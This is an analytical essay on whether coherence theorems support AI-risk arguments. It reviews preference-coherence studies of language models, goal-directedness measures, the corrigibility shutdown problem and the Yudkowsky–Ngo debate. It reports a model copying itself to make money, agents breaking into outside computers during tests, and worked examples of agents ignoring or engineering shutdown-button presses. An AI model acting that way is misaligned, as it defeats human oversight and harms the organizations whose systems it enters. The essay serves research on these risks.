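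Finding a utility function can be trivial. Shah gives the example of an agent that always takes the option labelled "A". If the label counts as part of the outcome, we can fit a utility function to any set of answers. Mazeika and colleagues avoided this by averaging over both orders of the options, which makes such an agent look indifferent between everything. Once the outcomes are fixed, answers don't automatically fit a consistent ranking. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs, and random answers would fit a single ranking about once in ten million attempts.

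So the fitted function summarizes a real pattern in the answers. But it might not extend to outcomes that nobody asked about, or affect anything the model does apart from answering such questions. Mazeika and colleagues further interpret a model's decisiveness as a sign of completeness, although an agent that is exactly indifferent between many outcomes also has complete preferences.

Their test of expected utility compares the utility fitted to a model's choices about a lottery with the probability-weighted average utility of the lottery's possible outcomes. If $100 has a utility of 2 and $0 a utility of 0, an even chance of each should have a utility of 1. The two values were closer in larger models, even when the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves, as with an election.

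This differs slightly from the property in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Their utilities come from preferences between lotteries, whereas the fitted ones come from how often the model's answers to the same question vary. A perfect expected utility maximizer with no ties would always give the same answer, so its answers about sure outcomes would show only how it ranks them. The trend is still informative, because a model whose answers didn't depend on probabilities would be unlikely to produce it.

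### Whether more capable models are more coherent

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) present the main challenge to this finding in *Incoherent Values?*. They argue that coherent preferences should extend to improved versions of the same outcomes. If a model prefers a 20% fall in poverty to a 10% fall, and a 10% fall to a kayak, it should also prefer the 20% fall to the kayak. Otherwise its preferences are circular.

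Researchers used outcomes from *Utility Engineering* to build 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome ordered from least to most worth choosing. They had models choose between every version and each of 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair. For each ladder and comparison outcome, a model passes if improving the ladder's outcome never makes the model less likely to choose it. Across 16 model configurations, the average pass rate was 59.5%. But when the choice was between two versions from the same ladder, the same models chose the better one 97.3% of the time.

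Coherence didn't rise steadily with size within the one family where they compared three sizes. Letting the model reason first helped more:

| Model | Pass rate without reasoning | Pass rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The pass rate is harsh in that a single small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure. When Ajayi and colleagues fitted the closest steadily rising curve to each set of results, it matched well, with an average R² of 0.93 (1 would be a perfect fit). The pass rate is also lenient, because a model that ignored the improvements altogether would never become less likely to choose a better version and so would always pass. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, 80.1% with reasoning, but its average choices changed little across the seven versions. The ranking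 of models is therefore hard to interpret, though the failures are real departures from a single utility function.

Other evidence supports the original trend. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models choices between tasks and made them start on the task they chose, rather than only asking for their preferences. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer circular ones. This is compatible with the ladder results, because Wang and colleagues counted circular preferences among fixed options and compared models of very different ability, while Ajayi and colleagues varied the options and compared models of different sizes within a family. Models may be getting better at ranking a given list without having values that extend reliably beyond it.

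Coherence also depends on what the choices are about. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on 12 sets of moral choices each, varying how serious the situations were and the order of the options. In 36 of the 60 sets, the choices fit a single ranking of moral principles, but no model's choices did so in all 12 of its sets. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' price judgments are consistent with each other. For example, someone who would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a vase should pay $10 to swap the vase for the lamp. The models' answers didn't fit a single utility function. But the models were estimating what a person would pay, so the inconsistencies may reflect poor estimates rather than incoherent preferences of their own.

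*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) measures coherence by separating a model's error into bias, the part that stays the same when the model repeats a task, and variance, the part that changes between attempts. A model that books a different wrong hotel each time has more variance than one that always books the same wrong hotel. Errors count as less coherent when variance makes up a larger share of them, and that share grew the longer models spent reasoning and acting. The effect of model size differed between experiments, and in several of them larger models had less coherent errors than smaller ones.

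The growing share of error due to variance counts against the prediction that capable systems will fail mainly by consistently pursuing the wrong goal. But that share can grow while total error falls. If bias drops from 0.4 to 0.05 and variance from 0.2 to 0.1, variance's share doubles from a third to two thirds, while total error falls to a quarter of what it was. The measure is also based on task results rather than preferences, so a model could make erratic errors without violating any of the axioms.

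### Whether fitted preferences guide behaviour

The coherence argument is supposed to predict what systems will do, so it matters whether a fitted utility function predicts anything outside the questionnaire. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This extends the evidence only modestly, because the models are still stating preferences.

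Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ran a more demanding test in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They fitted utilities for seven models in the same way, and these predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations. The prompt promised that if the text won a competition, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the texts against one another without seeing the promise.

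The texts written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task had a reliable effect in the predicted direction. The test was sensitive enough to detect other differences. Prompts that urged the model to make a strong effort improved the text in 25 of the 28 combinations. When winning would fund something harmful, the texts were worse and won only 40.5% of the time against texts written without any such promise.

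A model could have real preferences but not believe that a fictional sponsor would fund anything, or it might put the same effort into all its writing unless a prompt changes its idea of the task. The result still shows that consistent answers don't imply goal-directed action, at least for these models and tasks. In Thorstad's terms, a ranking of outcomes doesn't establish that a model pursues goals.

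*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a measure of goal-directedness based on behaviour. It compares two ways of generating a policy. One picks a policy at random. The other picks a reward function at random and then finds a policy that is nearly optimal for it. The more likely a policy is under the second method relative to the first, the more goal-directed it is by this measure.

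The robot can stay at the desk, in the library or in the garage, or move between any two in one step. There are 27 policies, so each has a probability of 1/27 if we pick one at random. If we instead draw a separate random reward for each place, the best policy is always to go to the most rewarding place and stay there. "Always go to the library" therefore has a probability of 1/3, nine times as high, and "always stay where you are" has a probability of zero. The measure avoids the triviality of fitted utility functions by restricting rewards to places, much as Wentworth did in his theorem.

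Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 small MDPs, with 10 states and 4 actions each, and trained a classifier to distinguish solved policies from random ones. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state, followed by how many other states it could reach next. Policies that could reach more states looked more goal-directed, as Turner and colleagues' theorems would suggest. But the MDPs had randomly drawn rewards, so the experiment confirms the theorems only in a setting that largely matches their assumptions. It doesn't test whether trained systems resemble the solved policies.

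Their test on a language model is less directly about goals. They trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B on either a few words of each answer or all of them, as a stand-in for rare and frequent rewards. A classifier could identify which training a model had received from its internal activity, even on a different set of maths problems. The classifier detects a trace of the training signal, but showing that this trace reflects a goal would take a further argument.

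### Power and instrumental goals

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value things as means to other things. They described 20 situations, each with two starting points and two possible endings. For example, one starting point might lead to the good ending 70% of the time and the other 20%. If the good ending has a value of 1 and the bad one 0, an agent that values the starting points only as means should value them at 0.7 and 0.2. Larger models' utilities fit this pattern more closely. The fit was much worse when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. The models seem to have learned what usually leads to what, and may not have worked out the value of each starting point from the probabilities they were given.

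To test for power-seeking, the experimenters scored how much power each outcome would give an AI and compared these scores with the models' utilities. Models tended to moderately favour outcomes that gave them power without coercion, and this didn't change with model size. Larger models were more opposed to coercive power, with some exceptions. These results don't fit a general tendency to seek every kind of power, though a model's statements about coercion may not predict its actions.

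Larger models rated futures in which their preferences had reversed as worse, and the stronger the preference, the worse they rated its reversal. This resembles Bostrom's claim that agents will protect their goals, but Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't indicate that current models actively resist changes to their values.

The same experimenters also found that models' utilities became more alike as the models became more capable, which they tentatively attribute to overlapping training data. Wang and colleagues found similar agreement in choices between kinds of question, where the rankings of two models typically had a correlation of 0.79. These findings matter for theorems that count permutations, because different models would rarely agree if training drew goals at random from all the rearrangements of a utility function. We can therefore study the goals that models share instead of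 treating every assignment as equally likely, though the agreement doesn't make those goals safe.

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025) examines instrumental goals more directly. It compares models trained heavily by reinforcement learning to solve problems, such as OpenAI's o1 series, with models trained mainly on human ratings of their answers. Its hypothesis is that the first kind will pursue instrumental goals more often. In one case, a model told to make money set about copying itself.

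Such a case shows that a model can produce this behaviour, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the two kinds of model also differ in age, ability and other training. It also doesn't test the power theorems, which compare many goals in the same environment. An experiment closer to the theorems would keep the situation fixed, give the model many goals, including some that shutdown would help achieve, and count how often it avoids shutdown. Even this experiment would use goals given in the prompt, rather than the goals from training that people worry about.

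In 2026, AI developers reported several cases of agents taking unauthorized actions, including breaking into outside organizations' computers during security tests. This behaviour fits instrumental convergence, because access and information help with many tasks. But METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated one such attack in August 2026 and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored. Training that rewards high scores could directly produce an interest in scoring, by reinforcing whatever helped agents learn what earns a score. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test whether agents still seek unauthorized access when it has nothing to do with a score.

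## What proponents say their arguments rest on

The more weight proponents put on a theorem, the more a flaw in it damages the case for AI risk. Some of their writings base the argument on the theorems, some treat the theorems as signs of a pattern that people can learn to recognize for themselves, and some don't use them at all. Yudkowsky has taken more than one of these approaches.

### Theorems as the foundation

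Omohundro needed a theorem to predict that self-improvement would produce an expected utility maximizer rather than only a system without circular preferences. His warning about the chess robot depends less on the theorem, because a robot with the goal of winning games has a reason to stay switched on even if no single utility function represents all its preferences.

Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* opens by asking why an AI would care that expected utility is popular with academics, and how anyone could know, having never seen an advanced AI. It answers with the coherence theorems. Yudkowsky plans to show that an agent that avoids dominated strategies must multiply its utilities by some set of numbers, then to work out what rules those numbers obey, and only then to call them probabilities. The whole account comes from results about loss, so any gap in those results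 is also a gap in the argument.

Yudkowsky wrote the essay for Arbital, a website that explained technical subjects. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* also includes looser results, which show only that beliefs or decisions with certain properties match a certain mathematical structure. This helps explain why Cox's theorem, which doesn't involve loss, appears on the same lists as the Dutch book results. But these looser results give no reason to expect an AI system to have those properties.

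An argument can also assume expected utility maximization by definition. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues asked how to build a powerful AI system that wouldn't resist correction. They wrote that almost all rational agents have a reason to protect their preferences from change, and in a footnote they defined rational agents as expected utility maximizers in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. This definition requires complete preferences, though it doesn't mention them, and the paper doesn't argue that real systems will have them.

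"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) models an agent with one utility function for normal work and another that rewards shutting down, and examines ways to combine them. It also requires that any new agents this one builds obey the shutdown button. Nayebi (2026), a workshop paper on corrigibility, still starts from its list of requirements.

A fixed reward for shutting down would give an agent a reason to get its shutdown button pressed or to keep it from being pressed, unless the reward exactly matched the value of carrying on. Soares and colleagues therefore examined a correction that adjusts the reward so that the agent always expects as much from being shut down as from carrying on. The agent then gains nothing by changing the odds of a press, and works as though nobody will ever press the button.

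The correction creates new problems. Suppose the agent is writing software for construction machines. Software that halts the machines on shutdown would give it a normal utility of 99, and software that ignores the button would give it 100. The shutdown function assigns −1,000 to runaway machines, but the correction adds 1,100, so the agent expects 100 whether or not someone presses the button. It therefore writes the software that ignores the button, and would do so however low a value the shutdown function assigned to the result.

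The other problem involves a coin that gives the agent 10 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5 on average. But the agent could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, when the agent gets 10, so the correction would raise the shutdown reward to 10 as well. The agent builds the arm because it then gets 10 either way. Similarly, an agent that couldn't reach its own button might do something destructive after bad luck to make people press it.

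Both problems come from having to rank shutdown and normal work on one scale. Soares and colleagues thought a solution might require abandoning utility maximization, though they didn't know what could replace it. Thornley, who takes the shutdown problem from their paper, proposes agents with preferential gaps, and so with incomplete preferences. If the theorems don't show that capable agents must have complete preferences, the results in *Corrigibility* still hold for expected utility maximizers, but developers may not have to build them.

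Thornley considered coherence arguments a moderately important part of the basic case for existential risk from AI. He was concerned that an error in them had apparently gone uncorrected for more than a decade, though anyone could have found it by looking up the theorems. Shah disputed that it had gone uncorrected. He had already argued that coherence doesn't require an agent to have preferences at all, which he thought was Thornley's point without the technical vocabulary.

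Even if Thornley is right about the history, the delay is evidence about how carefully people checked the argument, not about how advanced AI will behave. It should worry anyone who accepted the conclusion because they trusted the citations. It matters less to those with another reason to believe the conclusion, as Yudkowsky says he has.

### Theorems as signs of a pattern

Yudkowsky described this other reason in a series of online conversations in 2021 with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher. Ngo asked what a human's utility function would be defined over, and Yudkowsky replied that he could convey his concept of utility only through exercises. One exercise was to take an agent whose choices supposedly don't fit expected utility, and find a way to pump money out of it or to offer it money that it would pass up. He suggested doing this a few dozen times.

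Thornley collected other passages in which Yudkowsky makes a similar complaint, that people learn the formalism and then propose an agent that optimizes well without using expected utilities. Yudkowsky thinks they have missed that the expected-utility structure is what makes an agent good at optimizing. He was also frustrated by readers who see that a theorem needs infinitely many choices to identify a utility function and conclude that it is irrelevant to agents that make finitely many.

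In the structure Yudkowsky has in mind, an agent wants some things more than others, thinks some futures more likely than others, and combines the two to decide which plans get its limited resources. It needn't do this consciously. Ngo suggested an agent that turns down money for the sake of honour, and Yudkowsky replied that honour might help the agent reach a goal. Ngo objected that people often don't see their principles this way, for example when they have an instinct not to kill. Yudkowsky answered that these people still have this structure but fail to notice it.

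Ngo and Yudkowsky also disagreed about why human goal pursuit works outside the environment in which it evolved. Ngo thought it depends on people reflecting on their goals, or on the new environment closely resembling the old one. Yudkowsky thought the underlying pattern is so simple that it carries over to very different situations. Humans evolved to survive on the savanna, yet they went to the moon, and he considered the Apollo programme much deeper evidence for his concept of utility than anything in economics.

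*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that training for success produces something like wanting. When a program that a coding agent needs has crashed, the agent could report the problem and stop, or it could find a way around the problem and finish the task. If only finished tasks earn a reward, training will favour the second response. Over many difficult tasks, it will strengthen whatever makes an agent persist, even if no developer intended this.

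This argument doesn't depend on complete preferences. An agent with a preferential gap between an egg and an album can be just as persistent as an agent with complete preferences in getting the egg plus a dollar rather than the egg alone. The argument does require that this persistence extend to goals that outlast the training tasks, which selection theorems haven't established.

The failure of a theorem would therefore weaken this view, though much less than it would weaken Omohundro's. Yudkowsky's case that there is only one such structure relies on a dozen mathematical results pointing to it, and most of the usual theorems don't connect preferences with loss. His exercises also have exceptions. A student can always take money from the pizza diner, whose preferences are circular, but will fail with the owner of the Fabergé egg if the owner looks ahead and follows Thornley's policy. Someone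 who practised only on circular preferences would probably become overconfident.

### Whether the pattern makes predictions

Ngo mainly worried that Yudkowsky relied too heavily on abstractions. He thought that Yudkowsky's early writings had done this with recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly makes itself better at improving itself. Deep learning then produced powerful systems without it. Yudkowsky answered that his argument had been about how far AI could go once it was sufficiently advanced, and that this argument was still correct even though deep learning's progress had come first.

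Ngo replied that a forecast based on an abstraction also assumes that nothing else will make the abstraction less relevant. Yudkowsky agreed that people should state this assumption explicitly. It also applies to forecasts about goal-directed AI. Even if the most capable systems would all be goal-directed, other kinds of AI might change the world before anyone builds those systems.

Ngo then asked which successful predictions Yudkowsky's concept of utility had made. He argued that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits data they already have, and that testing predictions made in advance is almost the only reliable protection against this. Yudkowsky said that the theory's predictions tend to look like common sense. For example, it predicts that if a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, that person will look for another. He compared this to evolutionary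 psychology's prediction that people enjoy sex, which impresses nobody because everyone already knew it. He said that evolutionary psychology still explains why people don't have an equally strong urge to roll down hills.

He did offer one prediction about AI, that if developers train a large neural network until it solves many novel problems, it will tend to weigh outcomes by value and possible futures by likelihood, multiply the two, and use the results to divide limited resources between competing plans. He added that this would hold "by default, usually, roughly". Ngo wanted predictions that had already succeeded.

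Yudkowsky said that there were only two major examples of general optimizers to learn from, natural selection and humans. He argued that people who refuse to draw conclusions from them will rely on some other, unstated theory. Ngo thought that because there were so few examples, it was a bigger problem that nobody had used the theory to make successful predictions about them.

Yudkowsky asked whether probability was a deep theory by this standard, and what novel prediction it had ever made. Ngo mentioned applications of the central limit theorem, which describes how averages of many random quantities behave. Yudkowsky said he could then claim every useful algorithm based on expected utility as a successful prediction, but he considered this an easy victory that had little to do with whether such structures appear inside advanced AI. He seems right, and the same point counts against treating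 the theorems' success in mathematics as evidence about AI.

Yudkowsky said that if the question were about thermodynamics, he would dismiss his opponents' proposals as perpetual motion machines and end the debate, but he didn't claim the certainty of physics. He also gives some weight to advance predictions. In another session with Ngo, he called the language model GPT-3 some evidence for another person's views, because that person had made something like an advance prediction about it.

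A reader of the first exchange tried to provide what Ngo had asked for with a prediction about bacteria. Many bacteria can turn one substance into another and back, which uses up energy. The reader predicted that we can assign a value to each substance so that the cell suppresses any reaction that lowers the total. Suppose substance A is worth 3, substance B is worth 2 and a unit of energy is worth 1. Turning B and a unit of energy into A keeps the total at 3, so the cell can allow it. Turning A back into B lowers the total from 3 to 2, so the cell should block it until conditions change the values.

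The reader expected that if a cell ran both reactions at once, the apparent waste would have a purpose. Cells sometimes burn energy to keep a concentration steady or to respond quickly. A critic thought this expectation made the theory impossible to refute. The reader answered that if biologists looked and found no such purpose, that would be strong evidence against the theory. This is a real test, although it is hard to say when biologists have looked long enough to rule out a purpose.

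Even a success here would leave most of the argument about AI untested. The same reader distinguished coherence, which means not wasting resources, from steering towards distant outcomes. A system with plenty of resources can steer towards distant outcomes quite wastefully. A bacterium might run its metabolism without waste and still have no plans, so evidence that a system is efficient isn't evidence that it wants anything.

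We can now test Yudkowsky's prediction about neural networks more directly, since current models solve many problems that are new to them. So far, the results from Mazeika and colleagues' lottery questions favour it, but those from Zhou and Ackerman's writing tasks don't. A defender could say that the models in those tests weren't capable enough. For a future test to count, defenders would have to specify in advance which systems the prediction covers, which resources the systems are dividing, and what result would show that they were wrong, and nothing about the pattern itself prevents them from doing so.

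### Arguments that need no theorem

Bostrom and Carlsmith argue more simply that power helps with most objectives. According to Thorstad, Carlsmith's premise that some AI systems will seek power relies on power being valuable to agents with many different goals, and Carlsmith's premise that alignment is difficult relies on it being hard to find useful goals for which power wouldn't be valuable.

The argument doesn't require an agent's preferences to fit a utility function. Someone who can't compare the Fabergé egg with the wedding album still has a use for enough money to get both. The argument does require systems to have goals and to be reasonably good at pursuing them. Thorstad notes that many versions assume something close to expected utility maximization at this point, and that this may not be obvious. If the coherence theorems can't support that assumption, defenders can appeal instead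 to what developers train systems to do.

Thorstad objects that the conclusion is very strong and needs "a correspondingly strong argument". A system's goals would have to be more than slightly wrong, and he describes two ways they could be. The system might hardly mind disempowering people, or it might mind but care so much about something else that it does so anyway. For example, an agent that rates human disempowerment at −1,000,000 and each paperclip at 1 will still accept disempowerment if this lets it make more than a million extra paperclips.

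The usual examples of faulty goals are much milder. One agent, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, rewarded for the height of the top of a red Lego brick, stood the brick on end instead of stacking it on a blue one. An agent that learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful caused deforestation elsewhere. Thorstad points out that many such examples involve very simple systems. The agents that broke into outside organizations' computers in 2026 were far more capable, so his objection no longer applies to all the evidence. But even those break-ins don't show that a system would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to achieve its goal.

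Thorstad also thinks that researchers turned to theorems about power because the informal arguments had failed to persuade people. If so, showing that the theorems fall short doesn't refute the informal arguments, but leaves them as unpersuasive as they were before. Omohundro, by contrast, used a theorem from the start.

A theorem can weaken an argument that doesn't rely on one. Bostrom and Carlsmith claim that power is useful for most goals. Gallow's Russian roulette example and Tarsney's four outcomes show that this claim can be false or indeterminate when we know nothing about an agent's goals. Defenders can reply that they mean the goals training is likely to produce, not goals drawn at random. They then need evidence about training, just as Yudkowsky and Soares need it to argue that training produces wanting.
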